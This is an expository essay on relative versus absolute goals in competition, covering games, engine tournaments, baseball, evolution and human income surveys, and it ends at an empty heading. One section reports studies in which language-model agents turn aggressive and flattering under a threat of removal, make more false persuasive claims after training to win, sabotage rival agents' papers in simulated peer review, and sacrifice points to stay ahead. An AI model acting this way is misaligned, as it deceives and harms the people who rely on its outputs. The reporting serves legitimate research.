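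After three days of training on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger predecessor, by 89 games to 11.

In each training game, one copy of the program won and the other lost, so its average score against itself stayed at one half throughout training. A new version had an advantage only until it replaced the previous version as the opponent. As with chess players, only matches against older programs could show the improvement.

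A program that learns to beat its previous version doesn't always get stronger. In rock-paper-scissors, such a program would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and each new version would lose to the one two versions earlier.

### Leaderboards of language models

Some leaderboards rank language models, the programs behind chatbots, by direct comparison. On LMArena, people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Under chess scoring, each comparison gives the two models one point in total, so the average is half a point per model whether both answers are terrible or both are brilliant.

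Suppose two equally good models each score 0.5 against each other, and the organiser adds a new model that beats either of them 70% of the time. If all three meet equally often, each old model's average score falls to 0.4, although its answers are as good as before. The new model averages 0.7, so the overall average is still 0.5. The models' average rating can rise over time only if the organiser measures them against a fixed standard, such as an old model.

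Other leaderboards give every model the same set of test questions. Every model could answer 95% of them correctly, so the score is absolute, but only one can rank first unless there are ties. Luck has more effect on which model ranks first when their abilities are close. The top model is probably both good and lucky in which questions the test included, so its score tends to overstate its ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that this overstatement exceeded one percentage point on 7 of 14 tests. On 12 of the 14, the leading group contained more than one model. Adding questions reduces the effect of luck.

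### Language models under competition

A direct test of relative goals would compare the same language models under an absolute objective and a relative one, with nothing else changed. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) defines a competitive agent as one that maximises the difference between its own payoff and that of others, but doesn't model such agents. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) compares three sets of instructions, but all three tell the model to maximise its own final score.

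The nearest match is a debate experiment in *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Four leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, worked on a task together over several rounds. In the competitive condition, the models were also told that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the loser would receive nothing and be removed from the platform. Another language model rated the answers for boasting, aggression, inflammatory language and flattery, and these ratings together made up an "over-competition" score.

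| Task | Quality, ordinary debate | Quality, one winner | Over-competition, ordinary debate | Over-competition, one winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts (share correct) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Open research questions (factuality) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Persuasive essays (factuality) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.18 |

This competition would have harmed anyone relying on the answers. In the essay task, the share of answers that drifted from the topic also rose from 15% to 81%, although it fell from 25% to 18% for the research questions. When a neutral judge commented on the quality of the essays after each round, over-competition fell to 0.71 and factuality rose to 0.36. But a judge reduced the share of correct fact-finding answers from 0.20 to 0.10.

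These results don't isolate the effect of a relative goal, because the competitive instructions also threatened the models with removal. To separate the two effects, researchers could add a condition in which they remove any model that answers wrongly, however well the others do, so that the threat is just as severe but all the models can escape it.

Another approach is to tell agents how much weight to give to other agents' rewards. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) does this in Port of Mars, a game in which players earn points while keeping a shared system working. The paper expresses the weights as an angle, with the agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and the others' average reward on the vertical axis. At 0° the agent cares only about its own reward. At −45° it subtracts the others' average reward from its own, which is a degree of positionality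 of 1. An angle of −15° corresponds to a degree of about 0.27.

The player at −15° averaged 10 points, compared with 4 for a player at 60°, which gave others' rewards more weight than its own. The −15° player also used cards that harm the shared system 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the 60° player. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) sets out the usual classification, in which the boundary for competitive players is about −12°, so a player at −15° is only just competitive. Comparing it with a player at 60° mostly contrasts selfishness with altruism. Comparing players at 0° and −45° would be a better test of relative goals.

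### Costs to the audience

Training models to win can also affect people outside the competition. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and simulated audience members chose between them. One method trained the model on the messages most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The table gives the sales results for one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

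| Version | Win rate against the untrained version | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 2.28% |
| Trained on preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Trained on comments as well | 55.9% | 2.60% |

When the two trained versions competed with each other, the one trained on comments won 50.5% of the time. So if two rival sellers both trained their models, each would lose most of the advantage it would have had over an untrained rival, and customers would read slightly more false claims. The advantage held with real people as well as simulated customers. Real people preferred the pitch from the version trained on comments in 520 of 925 comparisons.

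The rise in misrepresentation from 2.28% to 2.60% is small in absolute terms, though it is a 14% relative increase. Some other increases were much larger. Disinformation in social media posts by the other model, Qwen3 8B, rose from 1.66% to 4.79% with the second method. But in Llama's posts it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so training to win doesn't always make a model less truthful. El and Zou compared models before and after training, but didn't compare relative objectives with absolute ones. A model trained to persuade customers without a rival might have learned to make the same false claims.

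Whether harmful tactics help an agent also depends on the rules. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten language-model agents competed for points by choosing what to post online, and each could see the others' standings. The three agents that chose harmful content least often took the top three places, and the two that chose it most often came last. Nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices, partly because the simulation penalised agents when their posts were removed. Yet agents kept choosing harmful content at high rates even after a penalty. Only one agent could finish first, but better choices by all ten could have raised most of their scores and reduced the harm.

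### Assigned scores and actual goals

In all these experiments the researchers assigned a score, and a system may not hold that score as a goal. Whether it does makes no difference to how many agents can come first, but it does affect whether an agent would make sacrifices to come first or keep trying once the instructions changed.

*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) provides evidence that agents' behaviour doesn't depend only on their assigned goal. Fifty language-model agents submitted and reviewed papers in a simulation that included two rings of five allied agents. Ring members sabotaged outsiders' papers at 75% of their opportunities under one acceptance rule and 80% under another, compared with 12% and 20% for agents outside the rings. Their goal was to get as many of the ring's papers accepted as possible, which gave them a reason to sabotage outsiders. Members told to count only their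 own papers still did so 39% of the time. A simple numerical program with that same goal did so only 14% of the time when it belonged to a ring and 17% when it didn't.

Models can also act as if they had a relative goal when nobody has assigned one. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) asked each of eight models to choose how many points it and another model would get. The last column of the table applies the formula for mixed goals to one of the study's sets of options, with the other model as the reference group.

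| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Own lead | Best choice if the degree of positionality is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | Below 1/6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | Between 1/6 and 2/3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | Between 2/3 and 3/4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | Above 3/4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 consistently gave up a point to finish ahead of the other model instead of behind it. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that took many points from the other model, even when it lost points too. These choices are better evidence than the paper's envy scores, because one part of the scores is supposed to measure self-interest but rises when a model gives up its own points. But the choices don't prove that the models care about being ahead. The prompts described an evaluation and told each model whether it was leading or lagging, so a model might have given up the point because it thought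 its task was to win.

Small changes in what models know about other agents can also alter their behaviour. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), a study of tasks that required sharing information, two smaller models did substantially better when they couldn't see the other agents' revenues. The researchers suggest that comparison with others had made the models competitive, but they hid error notices at the same time, which may also have helped. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that models tended to cooperate when the prompt asked them to maximise their gains over several rounds and explained that the game wasn't zero-sum. As in the contest models, an agent that valued only its lead over a single rival would have had no reason to cooperate with it.

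## Records of competitions in which everyone improved

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Since then, a computer program has been able to guarantee at least a draw against any opponent. The work began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak.

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so the team worked from both ends of the game. Their computers worked backwards to label all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces as a win, a loss or a draw, much as in the usual proof of Zermelo's theorem. They also searched forwards through about 10¹⁴ positions to connect the start of the game to the labelled ones. Players have to capture when they can, so the number of pieces falls quickly and play soon reaches a labelled position.

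The forward search could skip most of the game. To prove that Black can't lose, it had to find only one good move for Black in each position, but it had to consider every move White might make. The proof for White works the same way. For example, Black can start by moving a piece from square 9 to square 13. White has a reply that leads to a draw, and none of White's six other replies beats Black, so this first move leads to a draw. Black's other first moves would matter only if one of them could win, and the team showed that none can. The proof needed only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves.

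At most one player can win a game of checkers, and researchers have found that neither wins when both play perfectly. Go-Moku, in which players try to get five pieces in a row, also allows at most one winner, but the first player can always force a win.

A player who knew only the proof might not win often against weaker opponents. The proof doesn't necessarily show how to exploit an opponent's losing mistake, because the team needed to establish only that the game is a draw. The draw also depends on where play begins. Tournament organisers consider the standard start boring, so they choose the first three moves at random. In one of the 19 openings in the proof, White wins if both sides play perfectly.

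### Draws in correspondence chess

Chess has roughly as many positions as checkers has, squared, and nobody has solved it, but players have long suspected that it is also a draw. Chess History's *Chess Draws* quotes an 1842 book that claims every perfectly played game would be drawn and infers that better players might be possible, since matches between the best players included wins. Later results fit this idea. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), 75% of the 20 games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches.

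Correspondence chess comes closer to perfect play. Players have days to think about a move and may use engines, programs that analyse positions and suggest moves. The table shows the results of the last three world championship finals, in which every player plays every other player once.

| Final | Games finished | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |
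| 34th (began December 2024, still in progress in 2026) | About 57 of 105 | All | 100% |

One finalist outplays another even less often than these figures suggest. In the 32nd final of the championship run by the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to the forum post *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Without his games, 116 of the remaining 120 were draws. The ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) attributes the only ten wins in the 33rd final to the sudden death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, wrote that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws".

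In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd final, describes how much has changed since Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. Edwards won his title with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error.

The scoring fixes the average at half a point per game, as it did in Berliner's time, but the rules allow any number of draws, so the increase in draws is an empirical finding about what happens when players improve. Engines probably increased draws both by helping everyone avoid mistakes and by narrowing the gap between players who have similar engines. A narrower gap can't be the whole explanation, because two equally weak players often beat each other. Edwards also used modern engines to check his old correspondence games and found serious errors in almost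 all of them.

The finals don't prove that chess is a draw. Players who rely on similar engines could all be overlooking the same winning moves. In 2017, for example, Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a prepared move that both people and engines had missed. Such a discovery would probably be harder today, but a long series of draws can't rule out a forced win in chess the way the checkers proof does for checkers.

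When almost every game is a draw, chance events decide who becomes champion. Ten players shared the 33rd title because each drew every game except the one against Dronov. The other six finalists drew all 16 of their games, presumably because they had finished playing Dronov before he died. No finalist achieved the goal of becoming sole champion, though ten achieved the goal of at least sharing the title.

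Changing the scoring is one way to separate players who keep drawing. A reader's comment on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* describes a system that splits four points between the players in each game. A draw is scored 2–2 if material is equal or the game ends before move 31. Otherwise, the side with more material gets three points and the other gets one. This may produce fewer ties, but it does so by changing what counts as doing better than an opponent. Nobody knows whether a perfect player could force a 3–1 draw against another perfect player.

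### Unbalanced openings in engine tournaments

Another way to get fewer draws is to start from a position in which one side has an advantage. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a competition between chess programs, does this in its final, the Superfinal. According to TCEC's *Openings FAQ*, the organisers look for positions that aren't too likely to end in a draw but still give the weaker side a chance to draw. Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) describes how they used a script to analyse hundreds of candidates and chose 50 for the August 2025 final.

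The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides, so each has the advantage once. *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023) reports that 50% of the games were draws, and *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports 47%. In the forum thread *Komodo strikes first at the TCEC Superfinal*, users discussed an earlier final in which 93% of the games were draws. One argued that if organisers used biased openings to produce more wins, the openings, not the engines, would decide the games.

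This objection is largely right about single games. Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark* reports, for example, that in the 29th season Reckless beat Stockfish with the white pieces, and then Stockfish beat Reckless with White from the same opening. Both engines won a game, but neither gained a lead. To gain a lead from a pair of games, an engine has to do better with the advantage than its opponent does, which usually means winning with the advantage and drawing without it.

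Suppose two equally strong engines play a pair of games, and the side with the advantage wins each game with probability p and otherwise draws. One engine wins the pair if exactly one of the two games is decisive, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p) if the games are independent.

| Chance that the favoured side wins | Games drawn | Pairs that one engine wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
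| 10% | 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the bottom row every game has a winner but every pair is tied, so the organisers have a good reason to choose openings somewhere in the middle. The 47% draw rate depends heavily on that choice, which makes it weak evidence of how strong the engines are. In a championship without chosen openings, a change in the draw rate is better evidence of a change in play.

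In the final of the 20th season, the organisers arranged the openings from the least to the most unbalanced. Sadler reports in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that Stockfish and its rival Leela each won five of the first 70 games. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 and Leela three, so the share of decisive games rose from 14% to 40%.

This suggests that unbalanced openings can reveal a difference in strength that balanced ones hide. This match alone is weak evidence, because even if the engines had been equally likely to win each of the last twelve decisive games, Stockfish would have won at least nine of them about 7% of the time. But Sadler notes that Stockfish had also pulled away near the end of the previous season's final. Whichever openings the organisers choose, only one engine can win the match.

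### The disappearance of .400 hitters

Baseball's detailed records, which begin in the 1870s, show a different effect of general improvement. A batting average is a player's hits divided by his official attempts, so an average of .400 means a hit in 40% of them. Ted Williams averaged .406 in 1941, and nobody in the American or National League has reached .400 over a full season since.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in a 1983 essay in *Vanity Fair* that baseball hitters had become better rather than worse. Pitchers and fielders had improved along with hitters, and rule changes had kept the two sides in balance, so the league's overall batting average stayed at around .260. Meanwhile, weaker players improved or lost their places, and the best players approached the limits of human ability. Shermer explains in *Bicycles, Baseball, Bacteria & Bach* that the best hitters may be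 better than those of 50 years earlier but stand out less from the average.

A narrower spread can make extreme batting averages much rarer even if the overall average stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that hitters' averages follow a bell curve around .260 with a standard deviation of .045. An average of .400 is then about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and in a league with 100 regular hitters someone should reach it about once every eleven seasons. If the standard deviation falls by a third, to .030, then .400 is about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, and someone should reach it about once every 6,500 seasons.

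The records support the claim that the spread narrowed. Baseball Prospectus' *The Myth of the Golden Age* updated Gould's graph, dividing the standard deviation by the league average to allow for small changes in that average. The spread fell quickly in the early years, then more slowly in the twentieth century, and began to level off after 1940. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before or around the time of the last .400 season. Gould's theory requires only that the spread stay narrow after that, but his description of a steady decline fits the early decades better than the later ones.

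Changes in playing conditions might instead explain why the highest batting averages fell. Gould mentions night games, relief pitchers, artificial turf, a livelier ball and changes in the size of ballparks. If some of these made hitting harder for everyone, the league average should have fallen, but Leonard (1995), in *The decline of the .400 Hitter*, reports that it stayed relatively stable in Gould's data. This is a good reply to the idea that conditions became harder for all hitters, but it doesn't rule out changes that mainly affected the best ones. For instance, managers can bring in a fresh relief pitcher to face the other team's best hitter, which could reduce the highest averages more than the others even if no player had improved.

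Longer seasons may also have narrowed the spread. Luck has more effect on a player's average when he has fewer attempts, and teams in the 1870s played fewer than half as many games as they did in 1941. If hitters' true ability has a standard deviation of .030, luck would widen the spread to about .041 over 250 attempts but only to about .035 over 550. Some of the early narrowing could therefore have happened without players becoming more closely matched. The gaps stayed narrow after seasons reached their modern length, which is consistent with this explanation because luck's contribution would also have stayed about the same.

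The rules of baseball don't limit how many players can average .400. If the pitchers were bad enough, every hitter in the league could do it in the same season. But only one player can have the league's highest average, barring a tie, and that stayed true as players improved. The disappearance of .400 hitters is therefore an empirical finding, while having only one batting champion each year follows from the meaning of "highest."

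A baseball player wins the batting Triple Crown by leading the league in batting average, home runs and runs batted in during the same season, so without ties at most one player per league can win it each year. SABR's *Can Stephen Jay Gould's theory explain why there were no batting Triple Crowns in MLB for 45 years?* points out that a general rise or fall in skill wouldn't prevent someone from leading in all three categories. Narrower gaps between players could still make it less likely that the same player leads in all three. Each category would still have a leader every year, but 45 years could pass without a Triple Crown.

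### Extinction and the Red Queen

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that groups that had already survived for a long time were no less likely to die out than newer ones. This is surprising if evolution keeps making species better adapted. His explanation, that competing species all keep improving without getting ahead, has become the best-known account of such a competition, although species don't have goals in the way that chess players do.

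Van Valen plotted how many members of a group, such as trilobite genera (sets of closely related species), survived to each age. If 10% die out in every period whatever their age, 1,000 genera fall to 900, then 810, then 729. These numbers form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If older genera were safer, the line would flatten with age. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) reports that Van Valen found mostly straight lines across a wide range of groups, with a few exceptions, such as those caused by mass extinctions. He had hoped to show that risk rises with age, according to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis*.

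His explanation was that much of a species' environment consists of other species, which also evolve. If a predator becomes faster, its prey are in more danger until they become faster too. Van Valen called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. On this view, a species can improve a great deal without becoming any safer, because its predators, parasites and competitors improve as well.

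Later biologists often describe the hypothesis as a claim about fitness. *Running with the Red Queen*, for example, summarises it as saying that species keep evolving while their average relative fitness stays constant. But if relative fitness means fitness divided by the average, its average is always one, however the species evolve. Van Valen's original claim was about the risk of extinction, which could have risen or fallen with age, so the claim is a discovery if it is true.

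Nothing in biology fixes how many species survive, either. In *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy*, Van Valen treated organisms as competing to control energy. Even if that competition is zero-sum, every species may still get enough energy to survive. Early trilobites died out about twice as fast as late ones, and *Decline in extinction rates* describes evidence that the average extinction rate for fossil groups has fallen over roughly the last 540 million years. This decline shows that competition among species doesn't require a constant number of extinctions. It is still compatible with a group's extinction risk not depending on its age, since old and young groups could have become safer together.

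### Challenges to Van Valen's finding

Early critics questioned how Van Valen had analysed the fossils. In *Taxonomic survivorship curves* (1979), Van Valen conceded only that he had been slightly too lenient about poor data. Later researchers with larger databases found that age affected extinction risk in many groups. *The Red Queen Revisited* (2008) reports that older marine genera were less likely to die out than younger ones in most intervals of the fossil record. Researchers in Zurich analysed 20,000 shark and ray fossils from the past 145 million years and also found that younger species were more likely to die out, according to Nautilus' *What does evolutionary age have to do with a species extinction* (2025).

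Other groups show no effect or the opposite one. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found no effect of age on insects' extinction risk in stable periods, but found that older lineages were more likely to die out during the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago. The review *Origins of Biodiversity* concludes that some evidence supports an effect of age, but that its direction varies and that poor data and disagreements about how to define a genus make it hard to measure. Van Valen's result therefore seems to hold only for some groups at some times.

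Even where older groups are safer, they need not have improved. Suppose 1,000 genera never change. Half are fragile and have a 50% chance of dying out in each period, and the other half are robust and have a 10% chance. The fragile genera die out faster, so the genera that survive to be old are mostly robust.

| Period | Fragile genera at the start | Robust genera at the start | Share that dies out |
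|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 30% |
| 2 | 250 | 450 | 24% |
| 3 | 125 | 405 | 19% |

The risk falls from 30% to 19% because the fragile genera disappear first. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, tested whether this effect could explain the record of marine genera. In their model, every genus has a fixed toughness, and each extinction event removes the least tough genera until the number lost matches the fossil record. The model explained 25% of the variation in survival by age across 84 events, but it overestimated how often old genera survived. Adding some randomness to each event raised the share explained to 64%. Letting genera become tougher with age hardly improved the fit.

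This preprint contradicts Van Valen's finding, because extinction risk depended on age, with older marine genera surviving better. But it supports part of the idea behind his explanation, because there was no sign that individual genera generally became harder to eliminate as they aged. In *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, Johnson (2025) similarly argues that the Red Queen hypothesis is compatible with a higher risk for young species. For example, some may be at greater risk because they live in a small area, and others may seem to go extinct when they have only evolved into a new species.

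But genera could also have failed to become safer because changes in climate and sea level kept exposing them to new dangers, without any competition between species. According to the Court Jester hypothesis, a rival to the Red Queen hypothesis, such physical changes play the main role in evolution over long periods. Tikhonov and colleagues' model can't show which hypothesis is correct, because it doesn't distinguish between dangers from other species and dangers from the physical world.

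The model also can't show whether marine life as a whole became tougher. The researchers set the stress in each event at whatever level would remove the right number of genera. If every genus had been twice as tough, they would have set the stress twice as high, and the same genera would have been removed. The model can detect only differences between genera, just as chess results within a group that improves together show only differences between the players.

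## Surveys, experiments and income data on people

The rules of chess and baseball decide who wins, so anyone who wants to win has a relative goal. Someone who wants a good income might have an absolute goal, a relative one or a mixture, and only evidence about people can show which. In *Is More Always Better?*, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 students, staff and faculty members at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices would be the same in both, so they could buy twice as much in the second. About half chose the first.

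In the formula for mixed goals, u = x − g·m, the first world is worth 50 − 25g and the second 100 − 200g, in thousands of dollars. These are equal when g = 50/175, or about 0.29, and anyone with a higher g would prefer the first world. So the half who chose it didn't necessarily care only about being ahead.

| Degree of positionality | Value of earning 50 while others earn 25 | Value of earning 100 while others earn 200 |
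|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.29 | 43 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | −100 |

Anyone with a degree above 0.29 should therefore choose the first world, including some people who care more about what they have than about how it compares with what others have. If people compare incomes by ratio instead of by difference, the threshold is one third. An even split suggests a typical degree of around 0.3, if people answered as they would really choose.

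A single question shows only whether a person's degree of positionality is above or below a certain value. Researchers can estimate it more precisely by varying the incomes until the person likes both worlds equally. The degree is then the difference between the person's own incomes in the two worlds, divided by the difference between the average incomes. In 2002 Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala asked Swedish students to make a series of such choices on behalf of an imaginary grandchild, and estimated a typical degree of about 0.35. Estimates from some later surveys are nearer 0.5.

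At a degree of 0.35, a raise of $1,000 for everyone is worth as much to each person as a raise of $650 that nobody else gets. A person who gets no raise when everyone else gets $1,000 loses the equivalent of $350. Someone who gets a $1,000 raise while the average rises by $3,000 ends up slightly worse off, because 0.35 × $3,000 is $1,050. At this degree, people keep most of the benefit of general growth, but those who fall far enough behind can lose from it.

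The answers also depend on which good the question is about. The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes Solnick and Hemenway's finding that physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in their 1998 survey, and vacation time was the least positional. In their 2005 survey, health and safety were among the least positional. People also made more positional choices about good things, such as restaurant meals, than about bad things, such as unpleasant dental procedures. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the method in France and got mostly similar results.

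Evidence on who cares most about position is less consistent. The 2005 survey found that age, gender and income had no significant influence, but another survey quoted in *Mea Culpa* found that women cared more than men about relative income and consumption. The University of Vermont summed up a later survey by Solnick as "Just ahead of the Joneses". If people want only a small lead over the average, nearly everyone can have one.

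The people surveyed did not have to live in the world they chose. They may also have had absolute reasons for choosing the poorer one. Like the families bidding for beachfront houses, they might expect neighbours who earn $200,000 to outbid them, even though the question says that prices are the same in both worlds. Concern for others would favour the richer world, since everyone else earns eight times as much there.

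### Paying to make others poorer

Laboratory experiments can make people pay for their choices. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put 116 people into groups of four and let them win money by betting. Two players in each group also received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everyone knew this. After the betting, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6. All four could then pay to destroy, or "burn", one another's money, but they could not take any of it.

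In the main sessions, 62.5% of players paid to burn other players' money, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings to burning. Neither a purely selfish player nor an altruist would burn anything, so most players must have had some other motive.

Under the mixed formula, a player who compares their own money with the average of the other three gains g/3 from burning one unit of an opponent's money, because this lowers that average by a third of a unit. Burning the unit costs the price p, so the player should burn when g is greater than 3p.

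| Price of burning one unit | Degree of positionality needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |

If typical degrees are between 0.3 and 0.5, many people should burn at the lowest price and few at the highest. But Zizzo and Oswald found no relation between the price and whether people burned. The average amount burned did fall, from about 940 units at prices up to 0.10 to about 525 at 0.25, but the evidence for a price effect was weak.

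The formula also fails to predict whose money people burned. It makes every opponent an equally good target, but most players who burned money burned at least as much from the richest opponent as from the second richest, and at least as much from the second as from the third. This pattern held for 81% of the burners who were among the two poorest players in their group and 71% of those among the two richest. Players who received no gift burned about one extra unit for each unit an opponent had received as a gift, and much less for money won by betting. These players seem to have cared about whether their opponents deserved the money as well as how much they had.

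Some of the favoured players expected retaliation. One said he knew the others would burn his money, "So I fried them first". Because nobody could finish below zero, burning may also have been free for players who expected to lose everything. But the players who went bankrupt burned only slightly more than the rest, and the difference was not significant. One experiment in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo, 2000) carried out only the decisions of a single player chosen at random, so players had no reason to worry about what others would do. The results were broadly similar. Across that paper's three experiments, 80% of those who burned or redistributed money targeted richer players at least as heavily as poorer ones.

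People may destroy a rich player's money because they want to be ahead or because they want everyone to have the same amount. Letting them also pay to raise others' incomes helps separate the two motives, since a player who wants only to be ahead has no reason to do that. *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) describes a game in which people paid both to reduce and to raise others' incomes, and inequality strongly affected how often they did so and by how much.

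Four players can all achieve their goal if they want equal incomes, but not if each wants the most money. Counting every burned pound as evidence of a positional goal would therefore exaggerate how much people's goals conflict.

### Overspending in laboratory contests

People also spend more on contests than a selfish player who calculated well would. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments based on Tullock's contest and found significant overspending in 28. In the median study, people spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. For two players and a prize worth 100, that would mean spending 43 each instead of 25. In some experiments, people lost money on average.

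One explanation is that people value winning itself. In an earlier experiment, Sheremeta had groups of four play 30 rounds for a prize of 120. He then added one more contest, telling the players that the prize was zero and that they would still have to pay for their efforts. More than 40% made an effort anyway. Players who spent more in this contest also tended to spend more in the earlier rounds, although the correlation was modest, at 0.31.

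Some players paid to win even when there was no prize, which is among the most direct evidence that people want to win for its own sake. A few of them may have been curious, or bored after 30 rounds, but that would not easily explain why the same people also spent more than other players when there was money to win.

Mistakes explain part of the overspending. A confused player might choose any amount up to the limit, so a higher limit leaves more room for overspending. Sheremeta tested this with four players and a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium effort is 22.5. Players spent an average of 29.3 when the limit was 60 and 21.0, slightly below equilibrium, when it was 40. People who cared a lot about winning could still have spent more than 22.5 under the lower limit, so the result suggests that confusion mattered. It isn't conclusive, because players with the higher limit also had more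 money.

A wish to finish ahead explains the effect of adding players less well. In the contest models, players who care about their lead behave as if the prize were worth more. With n players and a degree of positionality g, they should overspend by a fraction g/(n − 1), which shrinks as rivals join. The table compares this prediction with an experiment by Lim and colleagues that Sheremeta describes.

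| Players | Overspending observed | Predicted if g = 0.3 | Predicted if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 61% | 10% | 33% |
| 9 | 230% | 4% | 13% |

A degree of 0.3 fits the two-player result exactly, but it predicts that overspending falls as the number of players grows, and observed overspending rises. A fixed pleasure in winning doesn't explain the rise either, because it would add the same percentage to the prize whatever the number of players. Confusion explains the rise better, because the equilibrium amount shrinks as players join while the average random choice stays the same, so random choices exceed the equilibrium by more and more. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, re-examine the data from the 30 experiments, in which overspending also rises with the number of contestants.

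So the median of 72% doesn't measure how much people care about beating others. People also don't overspend in every kind of competition. Sheremeta notes that in experiments on rank-order tournaments, which economists use to study promotions at work, average effort is close to what theory predicts.

### Learning what colleagues earn

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether other people's incomes affect how someone feels or whether something else affects both. For example, a high-paying department may also have longer hours or a better manager. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem by changing what people knew about their colleagues' pay without changing the pay itself. In 2008, the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper had put the salaries of California's public employees on a searchable website. The researchers emailed a random selection of staff at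 three University of California campuses about the site, then surveyed all staff there a few days later.

The email raised the share of people who had used the site from about 19% to nearly 50%. The researchers compared the answers of people who had and hadn't received the email, separately for those who earned below and above the median for their department and type of job.

| Effect of the email | Paid below the median | Paid above the median |
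|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with job and pay | Down by a tenth of a standard deviation | No significant change |
| "Very likely" to look for a new job | Up by 4.3 percentage points | No significant change |
| Dissatisfied and very likely to look | Up by 5.2 percentage points | No significant change |

These figures are averages over everyone who received the email, but it led only about 28% of them to use the site. If the email affected people only by sending them there, its effect on that 28% was about 3.6 times as large, or roughly 15 percentage points for looking for a new job. Most of the effect came from the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and it was more closely related to people's pay rank than to the size of the pay gap.

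Card and colleagues also considered whether learning that others in the department earn more might make people happier with their jobs, by leading them to expect higher pay in future. The low-paid employees instead became less happy with their jobs, which supports the idea that people care about the comparison itself.

But the satisfaction score included a question about whether pay was fair, and a person can think their pay is unfair without wanting to earn more than anyone else. Someone whose only goal is a higher income also has a good reason to look for another job after learning that similar work can pay more. Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, although respondents who had and hadn't received the email were similar in age, sex, pay and length of service.

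Under the formula x − g·m, people above the average gain as much from the comparison as people below it lose. In this experiment, the low-paid became less satisfied, but the high-paid did not become measurably more satisfied. Publishing the salaries therefore seems to have reduced total satisfaction, even though nobody's pay or rank had changed. Card and colleagues suggest that this gives employers a reason to keep pay secret.

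### Neighbours and income rank

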